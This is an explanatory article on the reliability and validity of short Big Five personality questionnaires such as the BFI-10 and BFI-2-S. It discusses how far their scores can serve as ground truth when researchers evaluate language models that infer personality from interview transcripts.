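# Short Big Five Questionnaires Such as the BFI-10 as Ground Truth for Evaluating Language Models

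## Personality questionnaires, reliability and the idea of ground truth

The Big Five are broad traits that psychologists use to describe how people differ: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists usually measure them with a questionnaire in which people rate short statements about themselves. Hundreds of studies have used the Big Five Inventory (BFI), whose original version has 44 statements, or items, and takes five to ten minutes. A ten-item version, the BFI-10, takes about a minute.

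More recently, researchers have used these questionnaires to test whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can infer someone's personality from what that person wrote or said. They normally check the model's answer against the person's own questionnaire score, which they call the ground truth. The term overstates the score's accuracy, because questionnaire scores contain measurement error, and a score based on two answers per trait contains a lot of it.

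### From items to a trait score

*The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) describes how the original BFI was developed. Expert judges picked the adjectives from an older 300-adjective checklist that belonged to one of the five traits, and analyses of how observers described other people narrowed these to about 100. The BFI's developers turned the most typical adjectives into short phrases, because people rate phrases such as "is relaxed, handles stress well" more consistently than single adjectives.

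The items below come from *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, which contains the whole BFI-44 with its scoring key.

| Trait | An item | A reversed item | Items in the BFI-44 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Is talkative | Is reserved | 8 (3) |
| Agreeableness | Is generally trusting | Tends to find fault with others | 9 (4) |
| Conscientiousness | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy | 9 (4) |
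| Neuroticism | Gets nervous easily | Is relaxed, handles stress well | 8 (3) |
| Openness | Has an active imagination | Has few artistic interests | 10 (2) |

People answer each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with 3 for neither. Agreement with a reversed item points to the low end of the trait, so the scorer first subtracts those answers from 6. The trait score is then the mean of the items. For example, if someone answers the five ordinary extraversion items with 4, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the three reversed ones with 2, 2 and 3, the reversed answers become 4, 4 and 3. The total is 31, and the score is 31/8, or about 3.9. Some sources, including the University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, use the sum instead.

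Questionnaires include reversed items because some people agree with almost any statement. On a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, the effect of this habit on the score cancels out. Four of the BFI-44 scales come close to that balance, but Openness doesn't, so someone who habitually agrees scores as more open than they are.

Each Big Five trait contains narrower traits, called facets. Extraversion, for example, covers sociability, assertiveness and energy, which often, but not always, go together. A short questionnaire has to leave some facets out.

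### Comparing a language model with a self-report

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used transcripts of American adults talking to an interviewer about recent emotional experiences. The speakers filled in the BFI-10 in the same session. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to act as a clinical psychologist, and had it rate the speaker from 1 to 5 on each of the ten items. In a second version, the model gave one score per trait, in half-point steps. The model saw no solved examples beforehand. A companion preprint, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), calls the BFI-10 results of 518 interviewees "ground-truth Big Five personality scores".

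The design also works with longer forms. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), one language model interviews a participant, a second fills in the BFI-44 from the transcript, and the researchers compare its answers with the participant's own.

Researchers can compare the model's scores with people's self-reported scores in several ways. Pearson's correlation, r, shows whether the people the model scores high also score themselves high. For each person, the calculation multiplies how far the two scores are above or below their respective averages. It then averages these products over everyone and divides by both standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Adding a point to every score in one set leaves r unchanged, as does summing the questionnaire items instead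 of averaging them.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the prediction errors, in points on the scale, regardless of direction. Models with the same MAE can differ sharply in r. Suppose four people score themselves 2, 3, 4 and 5. One model predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another predicts 3.5 for everyone. Both have an MAE of 1.0, but the first puts everyone in the right order, with r = 1, while r is undefined for the second because its predictions don't vary. A low MAE may therefore only mean that most people score near the middle and the model predicted the middle.

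Cohen's kappa (κ) is for categories. Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high and counted how often the model and the self-report landed in the same one. Some of those matches are luck, and kappa takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Revelle and Condon (2019), in *Reliability from α to ω*, give the example of two raters who each assign 60% of cases to one category and 40% to the other. By chance, they would agree on 52% of cases, 36% in the first category and 16% in the second. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.18/0.48, or about .38. For psychiatric diagnoses, Revelle and Condon report a convention that treats .20 to .40 as questionable, .40 to .60 as good and anything above as very good. Plain kappa treats confusing low with high as no worse than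 confusing moderate with high, though weighted versions exist.

### Observed score, true score and reliability

None of these measures separates a model's mistakes from noise in the questionnaire. For that, psychologists use classical test theory, which Charles Spearman started in 1904. It begins with a split that nobody can observe directly:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average someone would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, use the example of one author's walk to work, which takes 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 the day after. His true score is 16. They warn that the true score isn't "Platonic Truth", because it includes any bias that recurs every time. A person who always rates themselves as more hardworking than they are has a true score that is too high.

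The next step is about spread. Error, on this account, has nothing to do with the true score, so the two variances (squared standard deviations) simply add up:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of error

Reliability is true-score variance divided by observed variance. Suppose a trait scale has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and so a variance of 0.64. If the error variance is 0.16, reliability is 0.48/0.64, or .75. The error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so if two people score 3.5 and 3.9, their true scores may well be in the opposite order. Extreme scores also tend to be extreme partly through luck, so the best estimate of a true score multiplies the person's distance from the group average by the reliability. With an average of 3.5, someone who scores 4.5 most likely has a true score nearer 4.25.

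To get any of these numbers, a researcher needs a second measurement. If two forms measure the same thing equally well and their errors are independent, they share only the true score, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. Because reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between people, it falls when the people tested are more alike, even if the questionnaire stays the same. Revelle and Condon give the example of an ability test, which is less reliable at a highly selective college than among young people in general.

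### Retest, alpha and omega

Published reliability figures for a scale disagree partly because a second measurement can mean several things. A person's answer to "I enjoy a lively party", another of Revelle and Condon's examples, depends on their lasting extraversion, their mood that day, what they take "lively" and "party" to mean, and chance.

Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A person's extraversion carries over from one occasion to the next, and so does their interpretation of a word like "lively", so both count as signal. Mood mostly counts as error. If the gap between occasions is too short, people may remember their answers, and if it is too long, they may have changed. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) chose a gap of about two weeks in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*.

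Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting. It comes from how strongly the items of a scale correlate with each other, which psychologists call internal consistency. Here mood counts as signal, since it colours all the items at once, and the personal reading of any one item counts as error. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation of r̄ between them,

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

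With an average correlation of .30 between items, a two-item scale has an alpha of .46 and a nine-item scale has an alpha of .79. The difference comes entirely from the number of items.

Alpha also assumes that every item reflects the trait equally strongly, which is rarely true. McDonald's omega drops this assumption by fitting a statistical model in which items can differ. There are two versions of omega. Omega total is the share of variance that is reliable for any reason, while general omega, often written omega-h or omega-g, is the share due to a single factor common to all the items. For ten anxiety items, Revelle and Condon found an alpha of .83, an omega total of .88 and a general omega of only .55, because the positively and negatively worded items partly formed separate groups. Omega doesn't help with a two-item scale, because the single correlation between the items can't determine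 two separate item strengths.

Alpha can be higher or lower than retest reliability. Revelle and Condon's mood items had alphas of .83 to .87 but retest correlations of only .36 to .39 after two days, as one would expect of moods. An impulsivity scale in the same tutorial had an alpha of .51 but a retest correlation of .70 after two to four weeks. Henry and colleagues reported a similar result for 416 people who twice took the HEXACO, a six-trait relative of the Big Five questionnaires. Its four items on unconventionality had an alpha of .54 and a retest reliability of .78.

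Retest reliability seems to be a better guide than alpha for judging a ground truth. Henry and colleagues compared both with how well people's self-ratings matched ratings by someone else, across the questionnaire's facets. Facets with higher retest reliability also had better agreement between raters (a rank correlation of .69), while alpha from the same sample had a correlation of −.07 with agreement. When the researchers calculated alpha from the students who had supplied the agreement data, the correlation was .52, but it dropped to .24 after they controlled for retest reliability.

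### How length changes reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts what happens to reliability when a scale gets longer or shorter. If n is the new length divided by the old one,

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

If an eight-item scale with a reliability of .80 is cut to two items, n is one quarter and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .50. The arithmetic is easier with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is reliability divided by one minus reliability and grows in proportion to length. A reliability of .80 is a ratio of 4 to 1, and a quarter of the items reduces it to 1 to 1, or a reliability of .50. Six items give .75 and eighteen give .90, so the first few added items raise reliability far more than later ones.

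The formula assumes that the items are interchangeable, which they seldom are in a short form. Developers choose which items to keep, and they may choose two near-synonyms, which correlate well, or two items that cover different aspects of the trait, which don't.

That choice is about validity, the degree to which a score measures the trait it is meant to measure, which is separate from reliability. Revelle and Condon note that a test-maker could get extraordinary reliability by repeating one item many times, but it would be worthless. Soto and John make a milder version of the point with conscientiousness. A scale that covers only organisation will have closely correlated items and a high alpha, while a broader one that also covers productiveness and responsibility will have a lower alpha but predict more about the person's life. Reliability does limit validity, however, because a score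 can't correlate with anything else by more than the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of .50, the highest possible correlation is about .71.

### Attenuation

The ceiling is one case of a more general effect. Random error in either of two scores lowers the correlation between them. The errors are independent, so they add nothing to what the scores have in common, but they do add to the spread of each score, and the spread is in the denominator. Spearman wrote in 1904 that the real correspondence had been "attenuated", in a passage that the Personality Project website reproduces, and the word stuck. The formula is:

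observed r = true r × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose a language model's estimates correlate .50 with people's true scores. The self-report has a reliability of .75, and the model's estimates have a reliability of .95 because they hardly change when researchers rerun the model on the same text. The observed correlation between the estimates and the self-report is then about .42, which is .50 multiplied by the square root of .75 × .95 (.844).

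Researchers can run the formula backwards, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, to estimate what they would have found with perfect measures. In Spearman's own data, pairs of brothers correlated .52 on "mental character", and his correction raised that to .81. Using too low a reliability inflates the estimate. In the earlier example, where the observed correlation was .42, replacing the self-report's retest reliability of .75 with an alpha of .50 gives a corrected correlation of .61, although the true correlation is .50. Very short scales have low alphas almost by construction, so correcting with alpha can easily make a weak result look respectable.

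Psychologists disagree about whether to correct correlations for measurement error. Revelle and Condon cite Schmidt and Hunter, who listed 26 ways in which ignoring measurement error can hold research back. They also cite Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who think correcting with classical reliabilities is a mistake because a true score is only an expected score and need not be the trait. The correction can estimate the correlation with the average of infinitely many BFI-10s, but whether that average is the person's extraversion is a question of validity.

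A low correlation is therefore ambiguous on its own. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* notes that either the variables are unrelated or they were measured unreliably. Mean absolute error has the same problem. On the earlier scale, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a model that predicted every true score exactly would still miss the observed scores by about 0.32 points on average, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

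### A self-report is one view of a person

Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would record only what people think of themselves, or are willing to report, and the people around them see them somewhat differently. Henry and colleagues cite data on 2,863 pairs of university students and informants who rated them. Across the six HEXACO traits, self-ratings and informant ratings correlated between .46 and .61, with a median of .54. Measurement error explains only a little of this disagreement. The self-ratings had a median retest reliability of .88, and if the informants' ratings were equally reliable, correcting for both would raise the median correlation to about .61.

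Self-ratings agree with other people's ratings more closely on some traits than on others. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares self-ratings with informants' ratings on 30 facets in four countries. The average correlation was .32 in the German sample and .47 in the Estonian one. Across the samples, the correlation was .56 for assertiveness, which is easy to observe, and .32 for the values facet. In *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, colleagues' ratings correlated with self-reports at .53 for extraversion and .38 for agreeableness.

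These figures are a better benchmark for a language model than a correlation of 1. Like an informant, the model judges the person from outside, but it usually has a few thousand words to work from, while a colleague may have known the person for years. A model that reached a correlation of .50 with a long, reliable questionnaire would do about as well as someone who knows the person.

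## The BFI-10: two questions for each trait

Large surveys on politics, health or work often have only a minute or two for personality questions. For such cases, Rammstedt and John (2007), in *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, cut the BFI-44 to ten items, two for each trait, and developed the English and German versions together. John had co-written the original inventory. The International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same questions in many countries, has since used the BFI-10. Zhu and colleagues also used it to get personality scores for the people in their interviews.

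### The ten items and the scores they allow

Every item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who ...", and people answer on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the BFI-44.

| No. | Item | Trait | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is reserved | Extraversion | Yes |
| 2 | is generally trusting | Agreeableness | No |
| 3 | tends to be lazy | Conscientiousness | Yes |
| 4 | is relaxed, handles stress well | Neuroticism | Yes |
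| 5 | has few artistic interests | Openness | Yes |
| 6 | is outgoing, sociable | Extraversion | No |
| 7 | tends to find fault with others | Agreeableness | Yes |
| 8 | does a thorough job | Conscientiousness | No |
| 9 | gets nervous easily | Neuroticism | No |
| 10 | has an active imagination | Openness | No |

The scorer subtracts each of the answers to items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 from 6, then averages the two answers for each trait. If someone answers 4 to "is reserved" and 5 to "is outgoing, sociable", the 4 becomes a 2 and the extraversion score is 3.5.

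A trait score based on two answers can take only nine values, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Changing one answer by one point moves the score by half a point, compared with an eighth of a point on the eight-item extraversion scale of the BFI-44. The middle score is also ambiguous. Someone who answers 3 to both extraversion items scores 3.0, and so does someone who strongly agrees both that they are reserved and that they are outgoing.

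On some traits, people's scores cluster at one end of the nine possible values. In *Eine kurze Skala zur Messung der fünf Dimensionen der Persönlichkeit*, Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2013) had interviewers give the BFI-10 to a representative sample of 1,134 adults in Germany. The average answer was 4.30 to "does a thorough job" and 2.00 to "tends to be lazy", which is reverse-scored, so the average conscientiousness score was 4.15. With an average that close to the maximum of 5, many people must share the top few scores.

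### How Rammstedt and John chose the items

Rammstedt and John used five criteria to choose the items. Each pair had to contain one item for the high end of the trait and one for the low end. The two items had to describe different core aspects of the trait. The English and German forms had to use the same items. Each item had to correlate well with the rest of its BFI-44 scale. Each item also had to belong clearly to its own trait in a factor analysis, which groups items by how they correlate. The analysis gives each item a loading on every group, which is roughly its correlation with that group.

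The first criterion makes the BFI-10 better balanced than the BFI-44. Each trait has one ordinary and one reversed item, so a habit of agreeing with almost every statement cancels out in all five scores.

The second criterion makes the scale's internal consistency low, a drawback the developers knowingly accepted. Most of the disagreement about whether the BFI-10 is reliable comes from this choice.

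### Agreement with longer questionnaires and with friends

Rammstedt and John tested the items on four samples of students in the United States and Germany. They compared the two-item scores with scores on the full BFI-44 scales, a second measurement some weeks later, the NEO-PI-R (a 240-item questionnaire that measures six facets of each trait), and ratings by the students' friends or partners. The figures below are averages over the five traits.

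| Comparison | BFI-10 | BFI-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the full BFI-44 scale | .83 | – |
| Retest reliability | .75 | .84 |
| Correlation with the NEO-PI-R | .67 | .78 |
| Correlation with ratings by friends or partners | .44 | .56 |

The correlation of .83 with the BFI-44 looks like the strongest result, but it is the least informative. The two BFI-10 items are also part of the full scale, so the same answers, with the same errors, appear on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a full scale has eight items, all with equal spread, and the average correlation between items is r̄. The correlation between two of the items and the whole scale is then

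√[(1 + 7r̄) / (4 × (1 + r̄))]

If the eight items were uncorrelated (r̄ = 0), the formula would still give .50. With r̄ at .30, a common value for such questionnaires, it gives .77, although the two items correlate only .58 with the other six. A correlation of .83 with an eight-item scale corresponds to about .69 with the six items that the short form leaves out. The .83 does show how well the BFI-10 would have reproduced the ranking from the full questionnaire on that occasion, but not how well two separate measurements would agree. Agreeableness was the weakest trait, at .74, even though the shared items raise the correlation.

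The other comparisons use separate answers, and in these the BFI-10's correlations drop more than its retest reliability would suggest. If the short form differed from the long one only in having more random error, all its correlations with other measures would shrink by the same factor, the square root of the ratio of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of .75 for the short form and .84 for the long one, that factor is .94. The correlation with the NEO-PI-R should then have dropped from .78 to about .74, but it dropped to .67. Agreement with friends or partners should have dropped from .56 to about .53, but it dropped to .44. Random error alone would explain these drops only if the BFI-10's reliability were about .62 in the first case and .52 in the second.

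This is probably because some of the BFI-10's retest reliability comes from stable answers that have little to do with the trait. A student who doesn't care for art will say so in March and again in May, whether or not they are open to new ideas in general. That answer makes up a tenth of the score on a ten-item openness scale, but half the score on a two-item scale. Its consistency raises the retest correlation without improving agreement with a friend's rating of the student's overall openness.

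For a language model that estimates BFI-10 scores, the benchmark from people who know the person is therefore only about .44.

### Retest reliability outside universities

The general population gave less stable answers than students, who are practised at questionnaires. In 2013, Rammstedt and colleagues had 338 German adults answer the BFI-10 twice, six to ten weeks apart. Some answered an interviewer both times, while others switched between an interviewer and a paper form. The table compares these adults with the 184 German students whom Rammstedt and John had tested twice, six weeks apart.

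| Trait | Students, 2007 | All adults, 2013 | Adults interviewed both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .84 | .59 | .67 |
| Agreeableness | .58 | .50 | .49 |
| Conscientiousness | .77 | .59 | .63 |
| Neuroticism | .74 | .49 | .56 |
| Openness | .72 | .62 | .67 |
| Average | .73 | .56 | .60 |

The change of format explains only a little of the difference. The average was .60 for the 128 people who had an interviewer both times, and .57 or .48 for those who switched formats, depending on the order. The drop is larger than it looks, because a sample more varied than a student body should normally have higher reliability.

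These figures let us roughly estimate the error in one person's score. Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, gave the BFI-10 to 205 adults in Germany and found standard deviations between 0.78 and 0.95 points, depending on the trait. With a reliability of .60, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6 points, slightly more than the gap between neighbouring scores. Someone who scores 3.5 could easily have scored 3.0 or 4.0 on another day, even if their personality hadn't changed.

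### What two questions leave out

Agreeableness shows most clearly how much of a trait two items can miss. The BFI-10 measures it with "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others". Neither item covers helpfulness or kindness, so a generous person who is wary of strangers can score as disagreeable. Rammstedt and John found that the agreeableness score correlated .63 with the trust facet of the NEO-PI-R, but only .40 with altruism and .40 with compliance, the tendency to give way in a conflict. The score therefore shares about 40% of its variance with trust and 16% with each of the other two.

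The BFI-10's two Openness items ask about imagination and artistic interests. Unlike the BFI-44, the BFI-10 doesn't ask whether people are curious about many different things or are deep thinkers, so someone who reads physics for pleasure and never visits a gallery may get a low score.

The 2013 survey suggests that the two openness items don't measure quite the same thing. In the factor analysis, "has few artistic interests" had a loading of .92 on the openness factor (ignoring the sign), while "has an active imagination" had a loading of only .54 there and .45 on extraversion. "Tends to find fault with others" also loaded on more than one factor, with .66 on agreeableness and about .35 on both extraversion and neuroticism. The other eight items, including the one about artistic interests, loaded cleanly on their own traits.

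The extraversion and neuroticism pairs have a different problem. Each consists of near opposites (reserved and outgoing, relaxed and nervous) and measures one narrow thing fairly consistently. The extraversion score mostly reflects sociability and captures little of assertiveness or energy. The neuroticism score mostly reflects anxiety, so someone who is often sad but seldom nervous could score low, even though the BFI-44 also includes items about being depressed and moody.

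These gaps matter when someone else judges the person from a text. Suppose a language model reads an interview in which a woman describes years of caring for her parents and quarrelling with suspicious neighbours, and rates her highly agreeable. If she answers 2 for trusting and 4 for finding fault, her BFI-10 score is 2.0. The model's rating counts as a large error, though the model may have judged her kindness correctly.

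### Internal consistency in later samples

Published alphas and omegas for the BFI-10 differ widely, partly because the samples differ and partly because one set of figures belongs to a different questionnaire.

For *The development and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese Big Five Personality Inventory-15*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the BFI-10 to 256 students in Guangzhou. Its alphas were low, ranging from .25 for agreeableness to .55 for neuroticism and extraversion. The same students also completed a Chinese inventory with eight items per trait, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the weakness comes from having only two items. Two average items from the Chinese inventory would have an alpha of .47 for openness and .43 for agreeableness, while the BFI-10 pairs had .29 and .25. Brevity therefore explains only part of the problem for these traits, and the choice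 of items or their translation must account for the rest. For extraversion, the BFI-10 pair did better than two average items from the Chinese inventory, with .55 against .47.

A scale can be almost as short and still have a high alpha. Zhang and colleagues' own short form has three items per trait, picked for their high loadings, and its openness scale had an alpha of .81 among the same students. Its three items correlated .59 with each other on average, compared with .17 for the BFI-10's openness pair. But similar items produce a high alpha whether or not they cover the trait.

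The figures are higher in Germany, where Rammstedt and John developed one of the two original versions. Ecker, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Temperament and personality*, gave the BFI-10 to 73 adolescents and found alphas from .48 for agreeableness to .62 for neuroticism, although the form was designed for adults. The largest body of data comes from *Consistency of the Structural Properties of the BFI-10 Across 16 Samples*, in which Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner analysed about 60,000 people from eight surveys representative of German adults. Nagel and colleagues give that study's internal consistency as an alpha of .44 and an omega of .53. An alpha of .44 means that the two answers to a trait's questions correlate at about .28.

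The 60,000-person study was a response to findings that the ten items don't always group into five traits, especially in other countries. Holding the language and population constant let the researchers separate faults in the questionnaire from faults in translation or sampling. In nearly all 16 samples, the items grouped as the Big Five model predicts, and Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner judged the BFI-10 adequate for large surveys. This is good evidence that the German version measures roughly the same five things each time. It doesn't show that any one person's score is precise, because the pattern of loadings can be stable across thousands of people even when answers to the two questions for a trait correlate weakly.

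Outside Germany, the pattern is much less regular. Park, van den Broek and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the inter-item correlations of the Big Five Inventory-10*, collected answers from 10,560 people, mostly university students, in 28 countries. Omega averaged .47 in the 12 countries they classed as Western and .29 in the other 16. The next table shows the Western average, calculated from their figures for each country, alongside the alphas from China and from the German adolescents.

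| Trait | Chinese students (alpha) | German adolescents (alpha) | 12 Western countries (omega) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .55 | .57 | .68 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .48 | .23 |
| Conscientiousness | .36 | .55 | .42 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .62 | .67 |
| Openness | .29 | .51 | .35 |

Extraversion and neuroticism, whose paired items are near-opposites, have the highest values in every column, and agreeableness has the lowest. For openness, omega was only .14 in Australia, .08 in Canada and .15 in the United Kingdom, so in those samples, which used the English version, liking art and having an active imagination were almost unrelated. In some non-Western countries, even the better pairs had omegas near zero, such as .01 for extraversion in India and .02 for emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, in Nigeria.

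Park and colleagues suggest several causes, including translation and a habit in some cultures of choosing the middle of the scale. Mixing positive and negative items may also confuse people. For surveys that include non-Western countries, they propose using only positive wording. That would probably raise omega, but partly because some people agree with statements more readily than others. This difference raises the correlation between two positively worded items and, after reverse-scoring, lowers it between a positive item and a reversed one. Using only positive wording would also remove the score's protection against habitual agreement.

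They also recommend omega over alpha, and report that it gave higher values than the alternative they tried. But omega doesn't help with a two-item scale, so the difference between .44 and .53 in the German data shouldn't count as evidence that the scale is more reliable than its alpha implies.

The highest published omegas come from a different ten-item version of the BFI, not the BFI-10. Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*, reported omegas from .72 to .88 among 3,565 Brazilian adults. They chose the two items with the highest loadings for each trait in their own data, and didn't test Rammstedt and John's BFI-10 because its items had low loadings. They also calculated omega from polychoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the attitudes behind the answers correlate, as if the answers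 weren't limited to five options, and are usually higher than ordinary correlations. When Park and colleagues used the real BFI-10 with 280 people in Brazil, omega was .73 for extraversion, .31 for conscientiousness and .00 for agreeableness.

### Is a low alpha a fault?

In their 2013 validation, Rammstedt and colleagues argued that internal consistency is a poor estimate of reliability for a scale whose two items are meant to differ, and they reported only retest correlations. Their data on openness support this argument. Openness had the highest retest reliability of the five traits among German adults, at .62, although its two items correlate weakly in most samples. People answer both questions consistently over time, but the questions concern different things.

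The argument is right about random error, but it doesn't settle what the score means. If people's attitude to art and their imagination are nearly unrelated, the average of the two is a stable number that describes neither very well. An unimaginative art lover and a daydreamer who is bored by museums could both score 3.0 on openness. For someone using the score as ground truth, alpha overstates the noise, and retest reliability overstates how much the score has in common with the trait. Rammstedt and John's comparisons with friends' ratings and with the NEO-PI-R imply reliabilities of .52 and .62, which lie between the typical alphas and the students' retest figures. These are probably closer to the reliability that limits how well a language model's predictions can match the scores.

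### What the BFI-10 is for

Rammstedt and John recommended the BFI-10 for research with "truly limited time constraints". They didn't present it as an equal substitute for the BFI-44, and it did worse on every measure in their comparisons. The survey researchers who use it mostly want to compare groups or relate personality to something else across thousands of people, and random error matters far less for those purposes. If each person's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this adds an error of only 0.025 points to the average of 400 people.

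Relationships between personality and behaviour also still appear with short scales, though they are weaker. In the 2013 survey, conscientiousness correlated −.24 with having travelled without a ticket, neuroticism −.29 with satisfaction with life, and openness .25 with the number of books at home. Psychologists and political scientists disagree about how badly short scales distort findings of this kind. Park and colleagues advise against using such brief measures to draw conclusions about one person. Evaluations of personality inference do something close to that, because they compare the model's estimate with each person's score.

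Since agreeableness was the weakest scale, Rammstedt and John suggested adding a third item to it, "is considerate and kind to almost everyone", which covers some of the altruism that the other two miss. If the new item were as good as the existing ones, the scale's reliability would rise from .50, the retest figure for German adults, to .60 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The extra item takes a few more seconds to answer and leaves the scale with two ordinary items and one reversed. Zhu and colleagues used the ten-item form without it.

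The main alternative to the BFI-10 is the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, or TIPI, which Samuel Gosling, Peter Rentfrow and William Swann published in 2003. It also has one item for each end of each trait, but each item is a pair of adjectives, such as "extraverted, enthusiastic" or "reserved, quiet", and people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. That allows 13 possible scores per trait instead of nine. Its retest reliability over about six weeks was .72, and its alphas ranged from .40 for agreeableness to .73 for emotional stability. It correlated .77 with the BFI-44, a little below the BFI-10's .83, but the TIPI shares no items with the BFI-44, so overlapping answers don't inflate its correlation.

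## Thirty-item forms: the BFI-2-S and its relatives

A thirty-item questionnaire has six items per trait, three times as many as the BFI-10, and takes perhaps five minutes. The main one in the BFI family is the BFI-2-S, which Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017 along with a 15-item form, the BFI-2-XS. Both are shortened versions of the 60-item BFI-2, Soto and John's revision of the BFI-44.

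### The sixty-item BFI-2

The BFI-44 predates most research on facets and covers them unevenly. As Soto and John point out, its conscientiousness scale has more items about productiveness than about organisation, and "does a thorough job" belongs to both. Researchers later derived facet scores from the BFI-44, but some of these overlapped too much. The openness scale has few reversed items because English has many more adjectives for people with strong intellectual and creative interests than for people without them.

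Soto and John describe facing a trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity. A broad trait predicts more things about a person, but a narrow one predicts closely related behaviour more accurately. The BFI-2 measures both, dividing each of the five broad traits into three narrower facets. Each facet has four items, two of them reversed. The trait score averages all twelve items, so it is slightly broader than its BFI-44 counterpart. The facet scores are narrower and more distinct than those researchers had extracted from the BFI-44.

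The even split of ordinary and reversed items cancels out the effect of habitual agreement on trait and facet scores, but not on answers to single items. Soto and John suggest correcting each answer by subtracting the person's average answer to the whole questionnaire, taken before reverse-scoring. Since half the items point each way, that average should be near 3 for someone who responds only to the content, and a higher average reflects a tendency to agree. This correction would be useful when a language model rates each item separately, as in Zhu and colleagues' study. Without it, the model would appear to misjudge many items for a person who agrees a lot.

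Soto and John also renamed two traits. They changed Neuroticism to Negative Emotionality because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis, and Openness to Open-Mindedness because people outside psychology often take openness to mean sociability. Most other researchers still use the older names.

### The items of the two short forms

The BFI-2-S keeps two of the four items for each facet, one scored normally and one reverse-scored. The table follows the scoring key that UC San Diego publishes.

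| Trait | Facet | Ordinary item | Reversed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability | Is outgoing, sociable | Tends to be quiet |
| | Assertiveness | Is dominant, acts as a leader | Prefers to have others take charge |
| | Energy level | Is full of energy | Is less active than other people |
| Agreeableness | Compassion | Is compassionate, has a soft heart | Can be cold and uncaring |
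| | Respectfulness | Is respectful, treats others with respect | Is sometimes rude to others |
| | Trust | Assumes the best about people | Tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation | Keeps things neat and tidy | Tends to be disorganized |
| | Productiveness | Is persistent, works until the task is finished | Has difficulty getting started on tasks |
| | Responsibility | Is reliable, can always be counted on | Can be somewhat careless |
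| Neuroticism | Anxiety | Worries a lot | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
| | Depression | Tends to feel depressed, blue | Feels secure, comfortable with self |
| | Emotional volatility | Is temperamental, gets emotional easily | Is emotionally stable, not easily upset |
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity | Is fascinated by art, music, or literature | Has few artistic interests |
| | Intellectual curiosity | Is complex, a deep thinker | Has little interest in abstract ideas |
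| | Creative imagination | Is original, comes up with new ideas | Has little creativity |

Four of these items, on being outgoing, finding fault, handling stress and having few artistic interests, also appear in the BFI-10. The other 26 cover most of what the ten-item form misses. With two items each on intellectual curiosity and depression, the longer form can better describe someone who reads physics but never visits a gallery, or someone who is often sad but seldom nervous.

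The effect on a single score can be large. The BFI-10 gave an agreeableness score of 2.0 to the woman who had cared for her parents for years but distrusted and criticised her neighbours. Suppose she gives the same two answers to the trust items of the BFI-2-S, and rates herself 5 for compassionate, 1 for cold and uncaring, 4 for respectful and 3 for sometimes rude. After reverse-scoring, her six answers are 2, 2, 5, 5, 4 and 3, which average 3.5. A language model that rated her as fairly agreeable from her interview would now be about right, although neither she nor the model's rating has changed.

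The BFI-2-XS consists of the first 15 items of the BFI-2-S, one for each facet, so it covers all three facets of each trait. The BFI-10 cannot do this with two items per trait. However, three items cannot split evenly into ordinary and reversed. In UC San Diego's key for the BFI-2-XS, conscientiousness has two reversed items and the other traits have one each. Someone whose answers are all half a point too high will therefore score 0.17 points too low on conscientiousness and 0.17 too high on every other trait.

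### Two, three, six and twelve items

The table shows how the extra items should affect a trait score, assuming that the items of a scale correlate .30 with each other on average and that the answers to each item have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The reliabilities come from the Spearman-Brown formula. The last column gives the correlation a researcher would observe if a language model's estimates correlated .50 with people's true scores.

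| Items per trait | Form | Possible scores | Reliability | Error in one score (SD, in points) | Observed r if the true r is .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | BFI-10 | 9 | .46 | 0.65 | .34 |
| 3 | BFI-2-XS | 13 | .56 | 0.53 | .38 |
| 6 | BFI-2-S | 25 | .72 | 0.38 | .42 |
| 12 | BFI-2 | 49 | .84 | 0.27 | .46 |

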